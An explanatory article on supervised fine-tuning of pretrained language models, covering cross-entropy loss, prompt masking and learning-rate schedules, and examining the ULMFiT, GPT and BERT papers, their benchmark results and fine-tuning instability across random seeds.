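# Supervised fine-tuning of pretrained language models, from ULMFiT and T5 to its limits on harder data

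## What it means to fine-tune a language model with cross-entropy

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text to a task by continuing its training on inputs paired with the outputs it should give. The output may be one word, such as "positive" for a film review, or a full page of worked mathematics. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, list SFT as the second of four stages in training a modern chatbot. The last two stages rely largely on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training adjusts it according to their scores.

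### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can use. Google's T5, which Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

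Given the text so far, the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

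Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage. The network predicts missing or next tokens in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and training corrects it each time. The text needs no labels because it already contains the right answers. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text, a different skill from answering requests. When an early GPT model was prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since documents that contain one such request often contain several.

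Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any further training of a pretrained model on new data, whether it changes all of the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or only some. Further training on plain text, such as a collection of legal documents, is usually called continued pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and desired outputs.

### The loss

Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction was. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same one, the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For an input x with the correct class label c:

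L = −log p(c | x)

The loss uses the natural logarithm. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a classifier gives a film review a 0.70 probability of being positive. If the review is positive, the loss is 0.36. If it is negative, the classifier gave the correct label a probability of only 0.30, and the loss is 1.2. The loss is zero when the correct label has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

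A written answer is a series of such classifications, one per token, each a choice from the entire vocabulary. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is the form in which RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) state it in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*. Each term is the loss on one token, given the prompt and the answer up to that point. Since adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, the sum equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. In practice the training program averages over many examples, and how it averages matters a little. The standard formula in Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, divides by the total number of answer tokens in the dataset, so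 an answer of 500 tokens carries a hundred times the weight of an answer of five.

A small case shows what the loss does to a model. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, the model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training answer contains the second. The loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. To reduce it, training computes the gradient, meaning how fast the loss would rise if each logit rose. With the softmax written out, the loss is

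L = −z_c + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where z_c is the logit of the correct token. Differentiating with respect to any logit zᵢ gives

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The gradient is the prediction minus the truth. Here it is (0.7, 0.2 − 1, 0.1), or (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the second logit and lowers the other two, the first much more than the third. If one could shift the logits directly by this amount, the probabilities would become about 0.39, 0.50 and 0.10, and the loss would drop to 0.69. A real network has no such direct handle. Its logits depend on millions or billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation uses these three numbers to calculate how a change in each weight would affect the loss.

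The lower the probability the model gave the correct token, the more the gradient pushes up that token's logit. If the probability was 0.99, the token's entry in the gradient is −0.01 and almost nothing changes. If it was 0.01, the entry is −0.99. The gradient pushes each wrong token's logit down in proportion only to that token's probability. If the training answer has "purchased" where the model put 0.7 on "bought", the gradient pushes "bought" down as hard as it would push "sold" at the same probability, even though "bought" means the same as "purchased".

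Minimising this loss therefore fits the distribution of the training answers, and nothing in the formula measures whether an answer is good. If seven in ten training answers to some question begin with "Yes", the loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7, whatever the truth of the matter. The method is imitation, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, and it depends heavily on the quality of what it imitates. (They also show that one can rewrite the loss as a peculiar form of reinforcement learning, a reading behind some recent attempts to modify it.)

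### Teacher forcing and prompt masking

In the formula for a written answer, each prediction depends on the correct earlier tokens, y₁ to yₜ₋₁, rather than on the model's own guesses. Suppose the training answer is "It didn't have a laundry facility" and the model gave "had" the highest probability after "It". The loss reflects the error, but the next prediction still starts from "It didn't". This is called teacher forcing. It makes training efficient because the program has the full answer in advance and a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can compute the predictions for every position in one pass. After training, the model builds on its own tokens, including its mistakes, so errors can accumulate over a long answer.

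Pretraining scores the model on every token, but in fine-tuning most developers sum the loss over the answer alone. They set the loss on the prompt's tokens to zero, which they call prompt masking. With masking, the model still receives the whole prompt as input but is not corrected for failing to predict it. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, explains that a model that answers users does not need to write their questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. In conversations with several turns, some developers train on all of the assistant's replies and others only on the last.

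Masking the prompt may not give the best model. When answers are very short, it excludes most of the dataset's text from the loss. For such data, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that giving the prompt a small weight, between 0.01 and 0.5, improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) kept the full loss on the prompt, except for fixed formatting tokens.

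In the broadest comparison, Chatterjee and colleagues trained five models of roughly one to eight billion parameters on three datasets, trying 35 combinations of prompt weight and answer weight for each pair of model and dataset. Averaged over five benchmarks, the conventional setting never came first, and the best alternative beat it by 6.55% in relative terms. That figure probably overstates the gain, because the best of the 35 settings was chosen on the same benchmarks used to report it, which all but rules out a negative result. Even so, the gain was under 5% in nine of the fifteen pairs. On individual benchmarks, the best prompt weight was zero, which masks the prompt, in 32 of 75 cases. Masking looks like a sensible default, though some datasets would do better without it.

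### Steps, epochs and held-out data

Training proceeds in small steps. At each one the program computes the gradient on a batch of examples and changes the weights by

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η is the learning rate. If it is too high, the steps overshoot; if it is too low, training takes too long. Fine-tuning has a further reason for caution, because large changes can damage what the model learned in pretraining (at the extreme, researchers speak of catastrophic forgetting). The learning rate in supervised fine-tuning is typically 10 to 100 times smaller than in pretraining, according to the RLHF Book. The developers of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, used a peak of 0.0003 for pretraining and 0.00001 for fine-tuning.

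An epoch is one pass through the training data. Models are usually trained for more epochs on small datasets than on large ones. Chatterjee and colleagues made five passes over a set of 1,000 examples and one pass over a set of 150,000. Too many passes lead to overfitting, where the loss on the training examples keeps falling while performance on new examples gets worse. A large network can reproduce a small training set almost word for word, but this doesn't show how it handles new questions.

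Researchers keep some examples out of training. They use a validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop, and save a test set for the final measurement. When Raffel and colleagues fine-tuned T5, they saved a copy of the model every 5,000 steps and reported results for the copy with the best validation score, partly because the model quickly overfit the smaller datasets. For most of their experiments they did not use the test sets at all, so that test results could not influence their choices.

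A held-out test of this kind usually comes from the same source as the training data. A good score shows that the model learned more than the particular examples it trained on, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other kinds of examples. The phrase "harder data" covers that question and several others.

### What "harder data" can mean

People most often use "harder data" to mean problems that need more steps or more skill. RRV and colleagues tested Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on several mathematics benchmarks. In a single attempt, it solved 37% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty, and under 3% of those in AIME 2024, an invitational contest for strong American school students. With 64 attempts at each problem, it found at least one right answer for 88% of the MATH-500 problems and 32% of the AIME problems. A low score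 can therefore partly reflect a skill that the model has but rarely shows, which matters when judging what fine-tuning added. Difficulty also depends on the solver, since problems that a model with three billion weights cannot solve reliably are routine for the strongest models of 2026.

Training text can also be hard in the sense that the model assigns it a low probability. The loss measures this, and researchers often report it as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2; at 0.01 per token, it is 100. Text with high perplexity need not be difficult for a person. The birthplace of an obscure footballer is a single word and takes no reasoning, but a model may assign the right town almost no probability if the fact wasn't in its pretraining data. A long, correct proof can have low perplexity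 if the model wrote it. As the three-token example showed, improbable tokens also produce the largest gradients on the logits, so training on low-probability text can move the model further from its pretrained state.

The difficulty may instead lie in an out-of-distribution test, where the examples differ in kind from the training examples. A model can reach a low loss and a high score on held-out data from the same source as its training data but still fail when the format of the questions changes or when a card that counted as ten in training counts as eleven in the test. This is a known weakness of imitation, because demonstrations (full written answers for the model to reproduce) show what to do only in the situations they cover.

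An experiment can increase one of these difficulties without changing the others. Changing a card's value, for example, doesn't lengthen the arithmetic and makes it hardly any harder. A test that looks exactly like the training set can still include an unfamiliar fact. And a contest problem may need thirty steps, each of which the model would easily predict given the previous ones.

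## ULMFiT: fine-tuning a language model for text classification

Before 2018, researchers rarely fine-tuned a whole language model. To classify film reviews as positive or negative, for example, they usually started from pretrained word vectors such as word2vec or GloVe. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents one word, and words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. These vectors supplied only the first layer of the network. The layers above it started with random weights and had to learn everything from the labelled reviews, including how "not" changes the meaning of the words after it.

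Computer vision researchers were already taking networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuning them on their own, much smaller sets of images. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) did the same for text with a method they named ULMFiT.

### Transfer before ULMFiT

Others had tried to carry over more than word vectors. McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Learned in Translation*, trained a network to translate English into German, on up to seven million sentence pairs, and kept the half that reads the English. That half was an LSTM, a network that goes through a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, which carries information forward from the earlier words. They attached the LSTM's outputs, which they called context vectors or CoVe, to the ordinary word vectors:

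input = [GloVe(w); CoVe(w)]

where the semicolon joins two lists into one. A new network then learned the task from this longer input. On IMDb, a dataset of film reviews, accuracy on held-out reviews rose from 91.1% with GloVe alone to 91.7% with CoVe.

ELMo, from Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, used a language model in place of the translator and gave each task its own weighted mix of the model's layers. It improved on the previous best results in all six tasks they tried. In question answering, for example, it raised a standard score from 81.1 to 85.8. Both CoVe and ELMo froze the pretrained weights, meaning that training on the labels left them unchanged. Peters and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since a small labelled dataset then only has to train a small network. (For most tasks they did first train the language model further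 on the task's own text, without labels, and froze it afterwards.)

There was also some evidence against fine-tuning. In *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?*, Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016) trained an LSTM to classify film reviews by sentiment, then fine-tuned it on two smaller datasets. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.4% on a different set of film reviews, but fell from 90.8% to 90.4% on classifying questions by the type of answer they need, such as a number or a place. A network that compared pairs of sentences likewise gained about five points on new data for the same task but lost 0.2 points when the new task was to spot paraphrases. Both losses are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so fine-tuning neither clearly helped nor hurt on those tasks. Still, Mou and colleagues called the results "rather frustrating" and concluded that transfer in language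 works only between tasks that are close in meaning.

We can infer little about language models from this, because the networks had learned from labelled tasks. A network can learn to tell good reviews from bad ones without representing whether a question asks for a number. Predicting the next word draws on far more, including grammar, topic, tone and a fair amount of fact.

Dai and Le (2015) had already fine-tuned a language model in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*. They trained an LSTM to predict the next word in the task's own documents, then initialized a classifier with its weights and trained all the classifier's weights on the labels. The error rate on IMDb was 7.64%, compared with 13.50% for an LSTM that started from random weights. A variant pretrained to reproduce each review instead of predicting the next word reached 7.24%.

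Howard and Ruder wrote that Dai and Le's approach needed millions of documents from the task's domain to perform well. That fits the result on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of about 10,000 single sentences from reviews, better than the other results. Pretraining a language model on those sentences gave an error of 21.7%, slightly worse than the 20.3% without pretraining, and the best result, 16.7%, needed 7.9 million Amazon film reviews. The IMDb result needed only the 75,000 training reviews in the dataset, 50,000 of them unlabelled. Dai and Le had no source of general knowledge about the language, so their method depended on how much text was available from the task or something very like it.

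Howard and Ruder argued that fine-tuning a language model was a sound idea but that researchers did not know how to do it. Language models overfitted small datasets and suffered catastrophic forgetting when trained as classifiers. Many researchers seem to have thought the idea itself was hopeless. In the Latent Space podcast interview *The End of Finetuning*, Howard recalled asking his friends in the field whether it could work, and all of them said it definitely would not.

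### The three stages

ULMFiT begins with general pretraining. Howard and Ruder trained a language model on WikiText-103, a set of 28,595 Wikipedia articles totaling 103 million words. The model was a three-layer LSTM without attention, the main mechanism in today's transformers. It used a lot of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. This stage takes the most computation, but the same pretrained model can be used for every later task in that language.

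Next they continued to train the language model on text from the task itself. Film reviews differ from encyclopaedia articles in vocabulary and style. This step, now called continued pretraining, can use any available unlabelled reviews.

In the last stage, the language model becomes a classifier. Howard and Ruder put two new layers on top, ending in a softmax over the classes, and trained the network on the labelled examples. The new layers are the only part that starts from random weights. Their input is

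h_c = [h_T, maxpool(H), meanpool(H)]

where h_T is the hidden state after the last word and H is the collection of hidden states along the document. Max-pooling takes the largest value that each number in the hidden state reached, and mean-pooling takes the average. A review may run to hundreds of words and give its verdict in one sentence near the middle, which the final hidden state alone may no longer reflect.

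Howard and Ruder considered this last stage the most delicate. Training too aggressively causes forgetting, and training too cautiously takes many passes over a small dataset and overfits.

### Three ways to fine-tune more carefully

The first technique, discriminative fine-tuning, gives every layer its own learning rate. In vision networks, lower layers tend to hold general features and higher layers more specialised ones, and Howard and Ruder expected the same of language models. The general layers should therefore change less. The training step is the usual one, with a separate rate ηˡ for the weights θˡ of each layer l:

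new θˡ = old θˡ − ηˡ × gradient for θˡ

with the rates set by

ηˡ⁻¹ = ηˡ / 2.6

so each layer learns 2.6 times more slowly than the one above it. If the top layer has a rate of 0.01, the next has 0.0038 and the one below that 0.0015. The figure of 2.6 has no derivation. They tried it and it worked well.

Slanted triangular learning rates change the rate over time. It climbs quickly to a peak, so that the weights soon reach a suitable region, and then declines slowly while training refines them. For step t out of T steps:

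cut = ⌊T × cut_frac⌋

p = t / cut, if t < cut

p = 1 − (t − cut) / (cut × (1/cut_frac − 1)), otherwise

ηₜ = η_max × (1 + p × (ratio − 1)) / ratio

Here cut_frac is the fraction of training during which the learning rate rises, η_max is the peak rate, and ratio is the peak rate divided by the lowest rate. The number p rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Howard and Ruder generally used a cut_frac of 0.1, a ratio of 32 and an η_max of 0.01.

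With 1,000 steps, these settings make the learning rate rise for 100 steps and fall for the remaining 900, which gives the triangle its slant. At step 50, p is 0.5 and the rate is 0.01 × 16.5 / 32, or about 0.0052. The rate peaks at 0.01 at step 100, falls back to about 0.0052 at step 550, and ends at 0.01 / 32, or about 0.0003.

The two techniques apply both when the language model trains on the task's text and when the classifier trains on the labels. Gradual unfreezing is for the classifier only. For the first epoch, training changes just the last layer and leaves the rest frozen. Then it unfreezes the next layer down and trains both for an epoch, and so on until the whole network is training. One plausible reason for this to help is that the new layers are random at first, so the gradients they pass down are a poor guide to how the pretrained layers should change. (Raffel and colleagues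 later tested gradual unfreezing on T5, a very different network.)

### The results

Howard and Ruder tested ULMFiT on six datasets, using almost the same settings for all of them. The error rates, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training examples | Best earlier error | ULMFiT error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| TREC-6 | Type of question | 6 | 5,500 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
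| AG | Topic of news stories | 4 | 120,000 | 6.57 | 5.01 |
| DBpedia | Topic of encyclopaedia entries | 14 | 560,000 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Yelp-bi | Sentiment of business reviews | 2 | 560,000 | 2.64 | 2.16 |
| Yelp-full | Star rating of business reviews | 5 | 650,000 | 30.58 | 29.98 |

ULMFiT had the lowest error on all six datasets with a plain LSTM, where earlier systems had needed elaborate designs for particular tasks. The paper's abstract gives a reduction in error of 18–24% "on the majority of datasets", but only three of the six (IMDb, AG and Yelp-bi) fall in that range. The reduction was 4.8% on DBpedia and 2.0% on Yelp-full. On TREC-6, the difference comes down to one or two of the 500 test questions, and Howard and Ruder noted that it is not statistically significant.

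Each result in the table comes from averaging the predictions of two language models fine-tuned on that dataset, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards. On IMDb, a single model had an error of 5.30%, and the pair 4.58%. The earlier record was 5.9%, so a single model cut the error by about 10% and the pair by 22%.

One of the two systems that held the earlier IMDb record, from *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), also started from a pretrained language model, as Dai and Le had done. The IMDb comparison was therefore partly between two ways of fine-tuning a language model.

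Howard and Ruder also said that ULMFiT beat CoVe after pretraining on over a hundred times less data. This is true only if a whole Wikipedia article and a pair of translated sentences each count as one item. Counted in words, the 103 million in WikiText-103 would make seven million sentences of about 15 words each, which is roughly as much English as CoVe's translation model was trained on.

### What each part adds

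To find out which parts of the method mattered, Howard and Ruder removed them one at a time on three of the datasets. They used single forward models and measured the error on a tenth of the training data that they had held back. These are the results for different ways of training the classifier:

| Classifier training | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
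| Last layer only | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| Plain fine-tuning of all layers | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Plain, with a rate per layer | 5.57 | 6.21 | 5.62 |
| Gradual unfreezing alone | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Unfreezing and a rate per layer | 5.39 | 5.86 | 6.04 |
| Unfreezing and slanted rates | 5.04 | 6.02 | 5.35 |
| All three techniques | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Most of the improvement over training from scratch came from pretraining. On IMDb, plain fine-tuning reduced the error from 9.93% to 6.87%, and the three techniques together reduced it to 5.00%. Fine-tuning the lower layers also mattered, since training only the last layer gave a higher error on TREC-6 and AG than training from scratch.

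Gradual unfreezing alone helped on IMDb and made no difference on the other two datasets. The slanted schedule looks more important. With both in use, adding a separate learning rate for each layer changed the IMDb error by 0.04 points, or one of the 2,500 held-back reviews. It classified about two more questions correctly on TREC-6 and three or four fewer stories correctly on AG. The table has no row for the slanted schedule without unfreezing, so we can't tell from it whether unfreezing still had any effect when combined with the other two techniques.

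The difference in learning rates also makes the comparison less reliable. Plain fine-tuning used a rate of 0.001 for every layer, while the runs with a separate rate for each layer used 0.01 for the top layer, 0.0038 for the next and 0.0015 for the third. The top three layers therefore all had higher rates than under plain fine-tuning, which may explain part of the drop from 6.87% to 5.57%. These figures don't show how well plain fine-tuning would have done at its best learning rate.

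The effect of skipping an earlier training stage depended on how much text the task provided. On IMDb, skipping Wikipedia raised the error from 5.00% to 5.63%, while skipping the training on film reviews raised it to 6.99%. On TREC-6, which has 5,500 questions, most of them a single short sentence, skipping Wikipedia raised the error from 5.69% to 10.67%, while skipping the training on the task's text raised it to 6.38%. On AG, which has 120,000 stories, skipping Wikipedia raised the error only from 5.38% to 5.52%.

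In an online comment years later, Howard, writing as jph00, said Dai and Le had missed the critical first step, a general-purpose model pretrained on a large corpus. His own experiments support this for small datasets. On IMDb, though, ULMFiT without pretraining on Wikipedia still had a much lower error than Dai and Le's 7.64%, even allowing for one figure coming from validation data and the other from the test set. The rest of ULMFiT's advantage must have come from its network and how it was trained. Dropout in the language model contributed, since removing it raised the IMDb error from 5.00% to 5.98%. The IMDb results therefore give good support to the 2018 paper's claim that the obstacle was how people fine-tuned, provided that "how" includes the choice of network and its dropout.

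Under plain fine-tuning, validation error reached its lowest point early (after one epoch on IMDb) and then rose. With the full ULMFiT method, it stayed level or kept falling until late in a 50-epoch run. This makes ULMFiT easier to use, since the choice of when to stop training matters much less.

Howard and Ruder attribute the rise in error to overfitting and to the loss of knowledge from pretraining. The curves cannot separate the two causes, because they track only the error on the new task. Measuring forgetting would require testing the fine-tuned network on something it could do before, as later researchers did with larger models. The rise also does not explain why plain fine-tuning had the worse score in the table, because Howard and Ruder stopped those runs early, so the 6.87% error already reflects a favourable point in training.

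### A hundred labels

ULMFiT's most quoted result is that, with 100 labelled examples, it matched a model trained from scratch on 100 times as many. The paper's abstract doesn't mention that, for this result on IMDb, ULMFiT also had access to about 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Howard and Ruder explained this in a post for general readers, *Introducing state of the art text classification with universal language models* (2018). When the language model could train only on the text of those 100 reviews, ULMFiT matched a model trained from scratch on about 1,000 labelled reviews.

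On AG, the corresponding figures were 50 times with 100,000 unlabelled stories and 20 times without them. Unlabelled text is often cheap, so the larger figures are realistic for a company with a big archive and little money for labelling. Someone with only 100 documents should expect the smaller figures.

The choice of baseline also matters, because neural networks trained from scratch do badly on small datasets, and a practitioner with few labels might sensibly choose a much simpler method. In *Low-Shot Classification*, Usherwood and Smit (2019) compared ULMFiT with two such methods, naive Bayes and support vector machines, which typically work from counts of words and short phrases. They used each method to sort Amazon reviews and tweets into negative, neutral and positive, with 100, 300 or 1,000 labelled examples per class. ULMFiT was less accurate than both older methods at every size.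 On the Amazon reviews, with 100 examples per class, ULMFiT classified 45.0% correctly and naive Bayes 49.1%. With 1,000, ULMFiT reached 56.6% and the support vector machine 61.4%.

Usherwood and Smit gave ULMFiT no extra unlabelled text, to show the worst case. Their three-way sentiment task was also harder than telling good reviews from bad. They suspected that ULMFiT's vocabulary, fixed when it trained on Wikipedia, was a handicap on Twitter slang, but the Amazon reviews were ordinary prose like the IMDb reviews it had handled well. ULMFiT's ability to learn from few labels depended heavily on having plenty of other text from the same source. BERT, a larger pretrained network from Google, beat the older methods on the same Amazon reviews at every training-set size, with 59.5% at 100 examples per class, so fine-tuning could still work with few labels.

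Howard has since told Latent Space that his three-step approach was "actually wrong" and that he still did not know how to fine-tune language models properly. He now prefers to train on a varied mix of data throughout, including instructions and exercises, and to raise its quality gradually, because an abrupt change of data can make the model forget what it has learned.

By then the approach had spread far beyond text classification. Howard recalled in Latent Space a conversation that he and Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT at OpenAI, had with a reporter. Radford said he had not tried pretraining on a large general corpus because he was fairly sure it would not work. Then he read the ULMFiT paper and did the same thing with a bigger model, which became GPT.

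## GPT and BERT: one pretrained network for many tasks

ULMFiT needed three training stages and three special techniques, and it only classified texts. Two other systems from 2018 handled a wider range of tasks with a simpler recipe. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan et al., 2018) introduced OpenAI's GPT, and *BERT* (Devlin, Chang et al., 2018) introduced Google's BERT a few months later. Both teams replaced ULMFiT's LSTM with a Transformer, added one new output layer, and trained all the weights together for about three epochs at a low learning rate.

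Whatever an LSTM picks up at the start of a text has to survive every later update of its hidden state. A Transformer has a more direct route, called attention. At each position in the text, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of other positions and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

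Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d_k is the length of a key. In "The judge who had met the actors resigned", the position of "resigned" can draw directly on "judge", six words back. GPT and the smaller version of BERT each have 12 layers, and every layer runs this computation 12 times in parallel, each time with different weights.

### GPT: predicting the next token

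Radford and colleagues pretrained GPT to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. Each position could attend only to itself and to earlier positions, since otherwise the network could simply look up the answer. To fine-tune it as a classifier, they took the last layer's output at the final token, h_m, and passed it through a new layer with weights W_y:

P(y | x₁, …, x_m) = softmax(h_m W_y)

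The output h_m has 768 numbers, so a choice between two classes adds only 1,536 weights.

Many tasks have more than one piece of text as input. In textual entailment, for example, the model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Earlier researchers often designed a separate network for each such task. Radford and colleagues rearranged the input instead. For entailment, they joined the premise and hypothesis with a delimiter token. For similarity, where the two sentences have no natural order, they ran the network on both orders and added the outputs. For multiple-choice questions, they attached each possible answer in turn to the passage and question, scored each combination, and applied a softmax to the scores.

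During fine-tuning they also kept the language-modelling loss, at half weight:

L = L_task + 0.5 × L_LM

where L_LM is the next-token loss on the task's own input text. This does in one stage something like what ULMFiT did in two, and it is the opposite of prompt masking. Radford and colleagues wrote that the extra loss helped the model generalise, but their own comparison gives weak support. Across eight tasks, the average score was 74.7 with it and 75.0 without it. It helped on the three largest datasets and on one of the smallest, and hurt on the other four.

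Pretraining mattered far more, since the average fell to 59.9 without it. An LSTM trained the same way as GPT averaged 69.1, but it had one layer and GPT had twelve, so depth may explain some of the difference.

### BERT: filling in the blanks

A left-to-right model represents each word using only that word and the ones before it. This is a disadvantage in tasks like classification, where the whole text is available. Devlin and colleagues let every position in BERT attend in both directions. Next-token prediction would then be trivial, because each position could attend to the token it had to predict, so they hid some of the tokens and trained the network to recover them.

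BERT's pretraining computed the cross-entropy loss only on a random 15% of the tokens. Of these, 80% were replaced with a special mask token, 10% were replaced with a random token, and 10% were left unchanged. This mixture kept the network from depending on the mask token, which never appears in fine-tuning. BERT also learned to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first or came from elsewhere. The training text was the same collection of books that GPT used, about 800 million words, plus 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia.

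The smaller version, BERT-base, has 110 million weights, about as many as GPT. BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million weights. Every input begins with a classification token, and for classification the new output layer takes the network's output at that position as its input. To find an answer in a passage, the model instead learns two vectors, one that scores each token as the start of the answer and one that scores it as the end.

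For most tasks, Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three epochs. They used validation data to choose a peak learning rate between 0.00002 and 0.00005. The learning rate rose over the first 10% of training and then fell steadily to zero, much like ULMFiT's slanted schedule. They did not use ULMFiT's separate learning rates for each layer, gradual unfreezing or extra stage of training on the task's text. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's TPU machines.

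Cruz and Cheng (2019), in *Evaluating Language Model Finetuning Techniques for Low-resource Languages*, compared ULMFiT and BERT on Filipino product reviews, after pretraining both networks on the same Wikipedia text. With 10,000 reviews per class, ULMFiT was slightly more accurate, at 90.2% against 88.9% for the better of two BERT models. With 1,000 per class, BERT led by about two points. With 100, the BERT models scored 64% and 65%, while ULMFiT scored 49%, no better than chance. The networks differ in size and design as well as in how they were fine-tuned, so the result doesn't show that ULMFiT's fine-tuning schedule caused its lower accuracy on the smaller datasets, only that a larger network could manage without such a schedule.

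### The GLUE results

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, had combined nine tasks in English into one benchmark. They deliberately included some with little training data, to favour models that carry general knowledge of language from one task to another. These are the test scores that Devlin and colleagues gave for eight of the tasks (they left out the ninth because of problems with its data):

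| Task | Question | Training examples | Best before GPT | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 363,000 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence answer a question? | 108,000 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 67,000 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
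| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 5,700 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 3,500 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| RTE | Does one sentence imply another? | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |

The scores for MNLI, QNLI, SST-2 and RTE are percentages of correct answers. QQP and MRPC use F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and CoLA and STS-B use correlations.

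On the official GLUE score, which covers all nine tasks, GPT raised the record from 68.9 to 72.8, and BERT-large then raised it to 80.5. GPT scored below the best earlier system on half of the tasks in the table, though those were several different systems and GPT was one pretrained network with a different output layer for each task. BERT-large beat all of those systems. Its lead over GPT was 15.1 points on CoLA and 14.1 on RTE, but only 1.8 on QQP, so the tasks with few labels gained the most from better pretraining.

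BERT was trained on four times as much text as GPT, so reading in both directions may not explain all of its improvement. To separate the two effects, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT-base on all of BERT's text. When both models were trained without the passage-matching task, the two-way model scored 83.9% on MNLI validation data and the left-to-right model scored 82.1%. On finding answers within a passage, the two-way model scored 87.9 and the left-to-right model 77.8. Reading in both directions clearly helped, most of all when the model had to point to a particular word.

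Fine-tuning every weight mattered less on at least one task. To find names of people and places in news text, Devlin and colleagues froze BERT-base and trained a small LSTM on its outputs, much as others had done with ELMo. This approach scored 96.1, compared with 96.4 for full fine-tuning.

### Runs that fail by chance

Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the model with the best validation score. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured the problem by fine-tuning BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only two random seeds. One set the starting weights of the output layer, which make up 0.0006% of the network, and the other set the order of the training examples.

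The standard deviation of the scores was 0.3 points on SST-2, the largest of the four datasets, compared with 6.9 on RTE and 10.1 on CoLA. Some runs on the small datasets did no better than always giving the most common label. The two seeds contributed about equally to the variation.

The best of the 625 runs on RTE reached 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. On MRPC, the best run beat the published scores of several newer models. These figures overstate BERT's performance, because the highest of 625 scores on 277 validation examples is partly due to luck. But they support the warning by Dodge and colleagues that a team can make its model look better in benchmark comparisons simply by running it more times.

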